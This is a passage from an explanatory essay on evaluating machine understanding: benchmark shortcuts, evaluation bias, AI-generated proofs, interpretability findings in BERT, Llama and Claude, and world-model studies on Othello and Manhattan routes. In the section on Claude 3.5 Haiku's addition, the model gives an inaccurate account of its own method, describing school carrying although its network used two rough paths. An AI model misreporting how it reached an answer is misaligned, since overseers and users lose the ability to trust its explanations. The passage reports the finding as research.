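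In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the second smallest of the digits that occur least often, and this gave the right grid. In another, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by the code number of their colour, and to remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

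A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues compared the stated rules with the grids the models produced, and the two matched in over 90% of the cases examined, including cases where both were wrong. A bigger problem with comparing models to people is that the people saw pictures, so digits could not mislead them. Nobody knows whether people would find the same shortcuts in rows of numbers.

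The digits do affect models' scores. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as "?" for 1, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's scores in two runs of ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from around 23% to around 15%. So part of the original score depended on a notation that has nothing to do with the puzzles. But most of the score remained, which would be surprising if the model relied only on the digits.

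### Easy questions in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Google test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in families of four close variants, building each family from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in May or June 2026.

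By November, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family of questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The drop looks worse than it is. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its mistakes strike at random, the chance of four right answers in a row is

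0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

This is not far above the average that Kelly and colleagues found. A model that lacked a concept altogether would tend to fail a whole family, but the top five models had at least one success in every family, so their mistakes look more like slips than missing concepts. Also, 73% of the wrong answers from the study's 18 models were on visual perception, and a model that miscounts mugs may still know what "no steam" means. None of this helps users who need the right answer every time, and Kelly and colleagues designed the test with such users in mind.

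Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Its puzzles are small interactive games whose rules players have to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from the foundation that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% in the standard set-up. The score alone can't rule out that the model used unintended rules of the kind found in ConceptARC, although shortcuts should be harder to find in a game whose rules the player has never seen. The 30-point gap between the two set-ups also shows that a single score can badly underestimate a model.

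### Wrong answers from a capable system

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers are much better at spotting undeserved success in LLMs than undeserved failure. We excuse a good driver who fails the test from nerves, but when an LLM fails, people often conclude straight away that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", because people overlook other factors that may have caused the failure.

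One such factor is an extra demand that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. Suppose we want to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. We could ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or we could check which sentence it gives a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgments about grammar. Many people who speak grammatical English would struggle with that too.

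Comparisons with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

Some failures come from too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers choose before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". Its weights didn't change, so the early answer didn't show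 that the model was unable to solve the problem.

It isn't always clear which demands are extra. LLMs once did well at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this to show that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Others replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models were bad at. One could defend any failing model this way, by calling whatever it can't do an extra demand. The defence is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out false, such as that the model will succeed once it has a tool for counting.

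Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it does the task differently from people. They reject this assumption, as Block does in his example of the Martians, and care instead about whether the model's method works on new cases. By that standard, Claude's ConceptARC rule about the second-smallest digit is bad because it breaks when the colours get different numbers, not because people wouldn't think of it.

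People also make mistakes that we overlook when we compare ourselves with machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" to this habit of measuring others against an inflated picture of human ability.

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts recheck answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the cases they audited. With the flawed items corrected or removed, GPT-5.6-Sol solved over 90% of the problems on every benchmark, given four attempts.

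Even the wording of a sound question can hide what a model can do. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The median model solved at least one rewording of 64% of the questions it had originally failed, but failed at least one rewording of 18% of those it had originally solved. A score based on a single wording therefore includes both failures on problems the model can solve and lucky successes.

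### Proofs that nobody needs to mark

Mathematics avoids most of these problems, because a computer can check a proof line by line. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-open problems, with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. Each solution cost roughly $2,000 in computing. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) also mentions a July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. By November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are spread, and Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean version of its generalised form.

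These proofs are correct. They are also new, so the systems can't have copied them, and no programmer could have stored them in advance as in Block's lookup machine. But mathematicians have long wanted more from a proof than correctness. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Few doubted the result, but an essay in Boston Review quotes the mathematician Frank Bonsall's complaint that people can't achieve their own understanding "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box". The essay accepts that proof checkers guarantee correctness, but says they don't make us any wiser.

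Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a simple example of what a correct proof can lack. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, but it still looks like a coincidence. Another proof uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is N(a + bi) = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. And the norm of a product is the product of the norms:

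N(αβ) = N(α)N(β)

If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares. The result no longer looks like a coincidence, and the reader has learned an idea that is useful throughout number theory. Lean would accept both proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in a particular order, as well as whether each step is correct.

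Much of what mathematicians say about AI proofs concerns whether *people* will understand them. Collas calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product, and explicitly leaves open whether a machine could have understanding of its own. A system could in principle understand a proof that baffles everyone else, or find a proof that enlightens readers but that the system itself does not understand.

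Avigad's theory applies to machines more directly. He argues that to understand some mathematics is to have the abilities that let you reason about it successfully, whether a brain, an algorithm or a whole community has them. If we ask a teacher what it means for a student to understand groups (a basic structure in algebra), the teacher will list things the student can do, such as define a group, come up with examples, recognise them, tell different types apart and apply the theorems. No single ability is enough. Lean, for example, can check any step of a proof, but it can't find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on its own.

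Finding proofs is a much more impressive ability, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively, as Newell and Simon described. Avigad holds that understanding guides us through this search. But brute computation can also succeed on some problems, and certain programs produce correct proofs that fill terabytes. It therefore matters how widely a system's methods work. Collas asks how many attempts lay behind OpenAI's ten successes, a number the announcement didn't reveal. With that number we could judge how reliable the system is, but whatever the number, the system solved ten problems on which mathematicians had been stuck for years.

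Collas thinks that AI systems in August 2026 still lacked an important ability, choosing definitions. Avigad's example shows why this matters. Bernhard Riemann's definition of his zeta function made it possible for others to prove a major theorem about prime numbers decades later. According to Collas, AI results still relied on definitions and libraries that people had built, but nothing we know of prevents a system from learning to choose new concepts as Riemann did.

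If Collas is right, the systems lacked something that great mathematicians have. That is a poor reason to deny that they understood the mathematics they used, because hardly anyone who understands calculus could have invented it. A potemkin would be a better reason. For example, if a system proved a deep theorem about groups but couldn't tell a group from something that is almost a group, we would have to question whether the proof showed that it understood groups.

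## What do the mechanisms inside a model show about how it reaches its answers?

Researchers can look inside a neural network as well as question it. They can read every number in the network as it works, change some of those numbers and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. In the field called mechanistic interpretability, researchers use this access to try to find which parts of a network cause a particular behaviour and what those parts compute.

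### Probes and interventions

In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", "goes" has to agree with "boy", although "keys" is closer. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies how BERT, a small language model from 2018 that fills in missing words, gets this right.

They began with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information out of a network's inner activity. At each layer, BERT has a vector r of 768 numbers for each word. The probe learns 768 weights, θ, and a constant, b, and calculates

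P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here θ · r means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probe could distinguish singular from plural nouns almost perfectly at every layer. At the blank where the verb belongs, it could not distinguish singular from plural at the input but could do so almost perfectly by the middle layers, so the information must have come from other words in the sentence.

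This shows that the information is present, but BERT might not use it. The mud on a driver's boots may tell a detective where the driver has been, but it doesn't steer the car. To find out whether BERT uses the information, Lasri and colleagues intervened. They removed the part of each vector that the probe relied on:

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left, removed the information it found, and repeated this until no probe of this kind could distinguish singular from plural. The more information was lost, the more verbs BERT got wrong. So BERT had been using the information the probes found.

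The interventions also showed that BERT encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs, since erasing the verbs' encoding from a noun did not impair performance. They showed roughly when the number information moves from the subject to the verb's position. Erasing it at the subject impaired performance only up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, while erasing it at the verb's position did so only after the ninth.

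An intervention can mislead if it damages more than its target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses the same task and distinguishes the grammatical number of the subject, which should determine the verb, from that of another noun just before the verb, which should not. If an intervention erased both, a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret.

A representation must also be able to be mistaken, and explaining what makes a state mistaken requires a theory of content. Millière and Buckner describe a further test that assumes such a theory. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe detects "plural" in the model's internal state, and changing that state to "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably got the verb wrong because it had misrepresented the subject.

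### Addition on a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues used such methods to analyze a small network they had trained only on modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Their limit was 113, so 55 + 71 gave 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes what happened during training. The network was given examples but not the rule. It soon got all its training examples right while still failing on new sums, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

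The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. To add them, turn through one angle and then the other:

240° + 210° = 450° = 360° + 90°

A full turn changes nothing, so the answer is 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network does this with the sines and cosines of the angles, using formulas from school trigonometry such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

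It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. But near misses score almost as well. On the clock, 4 o'clock would score 0.87, and with 113 positions the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network therefore does the sum on five circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. The table shows why this helps, using just two circles. An hour is 30° on the slow circle and 150° on the fast one.

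| Possible answer to 8 + 7 | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

The right answer now leads its closest rival by 1 instead of 0.13.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account at several points in training by disabling the circle mechanism and, separately, everything else. The mechanism had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The network gave the same right answers to its training sums when it worked like LOOK-UP and later when it worked like EQUATION, so no one could have detected the change from those answers.

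### One adder for numbers, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM from 2024, uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Researchers had expected the model to use the clock method because it represents months and weekdays on circles.

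These neurons also use circles, but theirs repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, which suits decimal numbers rather than the calendar. On the circle that repeats every 5 steps, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but their positions on the other circles distinguish them.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activity from one question into another. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%.

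The transplants also showed where the model went wrong on some questions about months. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", but copying its activity from that question into an addition problem can produce the correct sum, 30. Across all the month questions the model got wrong, 63% of transplants produced the correct sum. In those cases the model could add but couldn't turn the sum into a month. Someone who saw only the wrong answer might easily have concluded that it couldn't add.

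This case also shows that finding a structure with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it. Llama does represent the months in a circle, which a probe can find, but it doesn't use that circle to add. The study covers only one model and only questions about adding forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February.

### Two rough methods and an exact answer

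Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a less elegant mechanism to add 36 and 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two paths through the network. As Queloz and Beckmann describe them, one path estimates that the sum is around 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

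Neither path can do the sum alone, but together they give the exact answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, so the method would fail.

When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method works, but the network didn't use it. Claude's abilities to do such sums and to explain them seem to rely on different mechanisms.

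### A diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues found these paths with a method called an attribution graph. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to reproduce the calculations of parts of the first. Only a few of the second network's units are active at a time, and each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers then work out how strongly each active unit contributes to later ones and keep only the most important links.

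Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical case and asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude's leading answer was "visual disturbances", and its second choice was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the question did not mention.

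The links in the graph ran from the patient's symptoms to features for preeclampsia, and from there to its other symptoms. If Claude had produced these answers just because the phrases often appear together in medical texts, the links should have run straight from the words in the question to the answer. Features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, were also active.

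When the researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia feature, Claude's leading answer changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of the rival diagnosis. This is much better evidence than the graph alone. A doctor who had ruled out preeclampsia would also move on to the next most likely condition. But the researchers tested only one question, and the links they found are specific to a few diseases, so the experiment doesn't show how Claude would handle a fracture, for example.

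### Good answers from bad mechanisms, and the reverse

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) shows a model reaching a right answer on a poor basis, unlike the networks described so far, whose methods suit the task. The researchers used software to find actors' names in film reviews, then replaced them so that certain actors appeared mainly in positive reviews and others mainly in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

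The model classified the reviews reliably. But according to Queloz and Beckmann's account of the study, parts of the network used the actor's name to bias the verdict before the model had fully processed the review. Swapping in an actor linked to the opposite verdict often reversed the classification. The researchers deliberately introduced this shortcut, so the result doesn't show how common such shortcuts are.

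A model can also contain a mechanism for valid reasoning and still misjudge an argument. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) examined syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. It found a circuit that tracks an argument's logical form regardless of its subject, and similar patterns of activity in models of several families. But other parts of the network, which carry knowledge of the world, interfere with this circuit. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this with two valid arguments. If all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, then all apples are fruits. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions (assuming there are any apples). The model is less likely to accept the second argument because its premises are absurd.

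The two papers interpret this differently. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* concludes that the models have not learned truly abstract logic, because their world knowledge contaminates the mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann say that the sound circuit is present but outweighed. One way to decide between these readings is to strengthen that circuit and see whether the model then answers correctly. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment that did this with a different task, balancing brackets, and raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. That is strong evidence of a hidden ability to balance brackets, but their reading of the syllogism results needs a similar demonstration.

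### Three accounts of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding in LLMs, each of which connects things in a different way:

- *Conceptual understanding* is having a feature that unites the many ways in which one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model declared that it *was* the bridge.
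- *State-of-the-world understanding* is having features linked in ways that match the facts, such as a link from Michael Jordan to basketball, or keeping track of a changing situation, such as a board game.
- *Principled understanding* is having a compact circuit for the rule behind many separate facts, as in modular addition.

One model can have mechanisms at every tier, alongside memorised text, so which tier an LLM is on depends on the task. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that a circuit like the one for modular addition stays fixed once training ends. Having it doesn't show that the model could discover a new principle while working on a new problem.

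Freeborn thinks that deep learning unifies its subjects only weakly. According to his "fractured understanding hypothesis", a system's competence lies in locally reliable fragments and not in a few general principles. He also expects what the system learns to fit poorly with the natural variables of the subject. Llama's adder supports only the second claim. It works in decimal, which is an odd fit for a calendar with twelve months, but it is a single mechanism that handles months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Claude's two-part method for 36 + 59 looks much more like what Freeborn describes. Freeborn developed his account for neural networks in general, and warns that for LLMs we need to ask separately whether they understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

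In a newer account, from September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann ask what we need the idea of understanding for. They imagine a doctor who has asked an AI about a puzzling patient and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The model's score on a medical benchmark doesn't settle this, because the patient is unusual. Its record on similar patients would help, but which patients count as similar depends on this patient's disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know. So the doctor needs to know something about how the model produced its answer.

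Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning features, links and circuits that match the structure of the subject closely enough to get such cases right other than by accident. This circuitry must be active in that case, be applied correctly and control the answer. They therefore separate the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry determines what the model does. They read the syllogism experiments as showing that the model's understanding has some depth but a weak hold. When the film classifier goes by the actor's name, sound circuitry does not control its answer.

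A defender could use this definition, like an appeal to extra demands in a test, to excuse any failure by saying that the right circuitry was inactive, misapplied or overridden. Researchers can check such a claim by looking for the circuitry and strengthening it.

### Two mistakes in reasoning about mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann also name two fallacies in reasoning about what is inside a model. In the *localisation fallacy*, someone finds a sound circuit that a model uses for a task, then finds cases where that circuit is inactive, and concludes that the model doesn't understand those cases. This overlooks that other sound circuits may handle them.

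A model can have more than one mechanism for the same task. In one experiment, researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that was enough to perform a task. They repeated the search twenty times, with a penalty for reusing connections, and found several sets with little overlap. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. When researchers suppressed a part of the network that supplied the name "Mary", later parts compensated.

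If erasing something from a model ruins its performance, as it did with BERT, the model was probably using it. Good performance after the erasure doesn't rule this out, because the model may have had a backup.

The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is the mistake of concluding that a model doesn't understand what it is doing because it relies partly on a crude rule of thumb. With people this is often a good inference. If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less", the teacher has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands. But Claude's rough estimate of 92 is also a crude rule of thumb, and it is part of a method that gets the sum exactly right.

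Claude's estimate helps because the last digit corrects it. In the film classifier, nothing reliably corrected for the actor's name, so swapping the name often reversed the verdict. If we find a crude rule inside a model, we therefore need to know what the model does when the rule is wrong.

### How far the evidence goes

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards, and Nanda's network could only do modular addition. Larger models are much harder to analyse and can memorise more. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if a small network can learn a general procedure, a larger one should be able to as well. They also cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better. Both points seem right, but adding months is far simpler than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and a circuit found in Llama doesn't show which methods the systems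 behind such proofs use. Developers increasingly publish evidence about inner mechanisms when they release new models, so this gap in the evidence may narrow.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that attribution graphs trace a "replacement model" that only approximates parts of the original. The researchers also cut millions of links down to a readable number, and whatever the replacement misses goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Even "the preeclampsia feature" is shorthand for several features with similar roles. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

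There may not be a single correct way to divide a network into features. The same method can give a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this needn't be a failure. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division by how well it helps us explain, predict and change what a network does.

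### Reliability without meaning

A deeper objection is that this evidence shows only that a model is reliable. A pocket calculator has sound circuitry for addition, which every sum activates and which fully controls the answer. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, it seems to understand addition well. They could accept this, since their definition is meant to guide trust and we are right to trust calculators, but hardly anyone thinks that "14" means anything to a calculator.

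Their definition of sound circuitry also presupposes some meaning. To check whether a network's states match the structure of a subject, we first need an interpretation of what those states stand for. The definition requires independent support for this interpretation but leaves open what would make it true.

Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical thing that does the representing, such as a pattern of activity, and the content is what it represents. Interpretability research is very good at finding vehicles, but explaining why a particular vehicle represents cats rather than, for example, cat-shaped things requires a theory of content.

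Researchers have traced the internal pattern Llama uses for addition to 28 neurons. The same pattern appears whether the question is about 6 + 8, six months after August or six hours after 08:00. The pattern could represent the number fourteen or a position in whichever cycle the question mentions, or it could represent nothing and only be a step towards producing the right word. Feucht and colleagues' transplants would have worked equally well under any of these interpretations, so they don't show which is right.

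## Do models that predict correctly contain a model of the world?

The 28 neurons that Llama uses to add months carry out a single procedure. A network might even build an internal copy of a whole domain, such as a game board or a city's streets, just by learning to predict what comes next. Researchers call this a world model, but they use the term in one weak sense and two stronger ones.

In the weak sense, a network has a world model if some of its internal states share the structure of the domain and the network uses them to get its answers. Some researchers also require these states to form a consistent whole. Others require that the network can use them to plan and work out what would happen if something changed.

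Suppose a postman has sketched a separate map for each of his rounds. Each sketch matches the streets and he relies on it, which is enough for a model of the world in the weak sense. But if two sketches put the church in different places, they don't form a consistent map of the town. Even a perfect map doesn't guarantee good planning, since someone who can't tell where they are on it won't find a way round a closed bridge.

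### Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colour of the discs on the board, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

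In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network started with no information about the rules or the board, and Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. Its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

Researchers could use probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes failed to distinguish black discs from white ones, but worked very well at distinguishing the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

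Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tested whether the network uses this inner board by editing it so that a square held a different disc from the one the moves implied. The network then almost always predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Othello-GPT therefore has a world model in the weak sense. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too learned the layout of the board.

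Researchers who studied how Othello-GPT works out the board in 2024 found a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board. It also gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many such local rules, although they couldn't rule out that it also has a single general procedure.

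The local rules produce a board that is nearly always right and that determines which moves the network predicts. That is enough for a world model in the weak sense, though some people take the rules as evidence that the network has no world model. The rules do give us less reason to trust the network in unusual positions, because a collection of local rules can have gaps where a general rule would not.

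### A taxi model with an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues asked whether networks could learn the street plan of Manhattan from directions alone. The plan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N, NW, E". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

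All of them did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Legal moves, however, are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because no column fills up until late in the game.

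They therefore set a stricter standard. Let L_world(q) be all the legal ways to continue from a situation q, which here means an intersection together with a destination. Let L_model(s) be all the continuations that the model accepts after a route s. The model has recovered the world if

L_model(s) = L_world(q) for every q and every route s that leads to q.

Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should therefore allow the same continuations. The random-walk model met this requirement only about half the time, and the other two met it at most 10% of the time.

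Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled northwest but ran east, and others would need flyovers. To test whether the model had the right map and only made occasional mistakes, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

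Finally, they forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's move with the legal move it ranked least likely, while keeping the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
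| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

### A good map with a poor sense of position

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a map that was almost entirely correct. They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. With these patterns they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. The network also encodes the streets. From its activity during a ride, a probe could predict where each legal move would lead, with 89% accuracy at intersections it had not seen in training.

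They then tested whether the network uses the map by "teleporting" the taxi. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reached the first, they removed that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and added the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection's pattern.

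The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of the taxi's moves were still legal, but it reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%. So a network can follow the streets and still be unable to plan most long trips.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the network's good map and the impossible one implied by its routes to the step that locates the taxi on the map. The network represents thousands of intersections in a fairly small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. On a difficult ride, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger. The network may then choose a move that is legal at that intersection but illegal where the taxi really is. Intersections with the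 same exits tend to have similar patterns, so many of these confusions don't lead to illegal moves.

The test rides were much harder than the training rides. The typical destination was 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. Training included almost no situations in which the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These made up 5% of the situations in the test but 57% of the illegal moves. The model's mistakes are therefore far from random, which also weakens the earlier check with random mistakes.

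Beckmann and colleagues tested their diagnosis by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move.

| Test of the random-walk model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs of routes with matching continuations | 52% | 69% |

The repair removed about two thirds of the failures on ordinary test rides, but only about a quarter of those on rides with detours. Poor tracking of position therefore causes some of the errors, but we can't yet say that it causes all of them. A more thorough repair might remove more failures, since this one changed only a single layer, or the remaining failures might come from some other weakness that detours expose.

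The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world by which routes a model accepts, and the random-walk model fails by that definition. Their evidence can't show that the map is missing, because a network with a good map can also produce impossible routes if it loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues show that this network has a map and uses it, but not that it can use the map reliably. The difference matters for improving the model, because a missing map has to be learned, while a model that loses track of its position might only need training on longer rides.

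The good map also appeared only in models trained on random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new trips, but the patterns for only 13% of the intersections passed the same test, and the street probe was right only 24% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' probe, which works differently, could usually read the taxi's position from this model, so the model must contain some information about where the taxi is, but its success at finding routes is poor evidence that it has a map.

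### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew they move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton explained it with gravity, which also accounts for much else, such as falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity.

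They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

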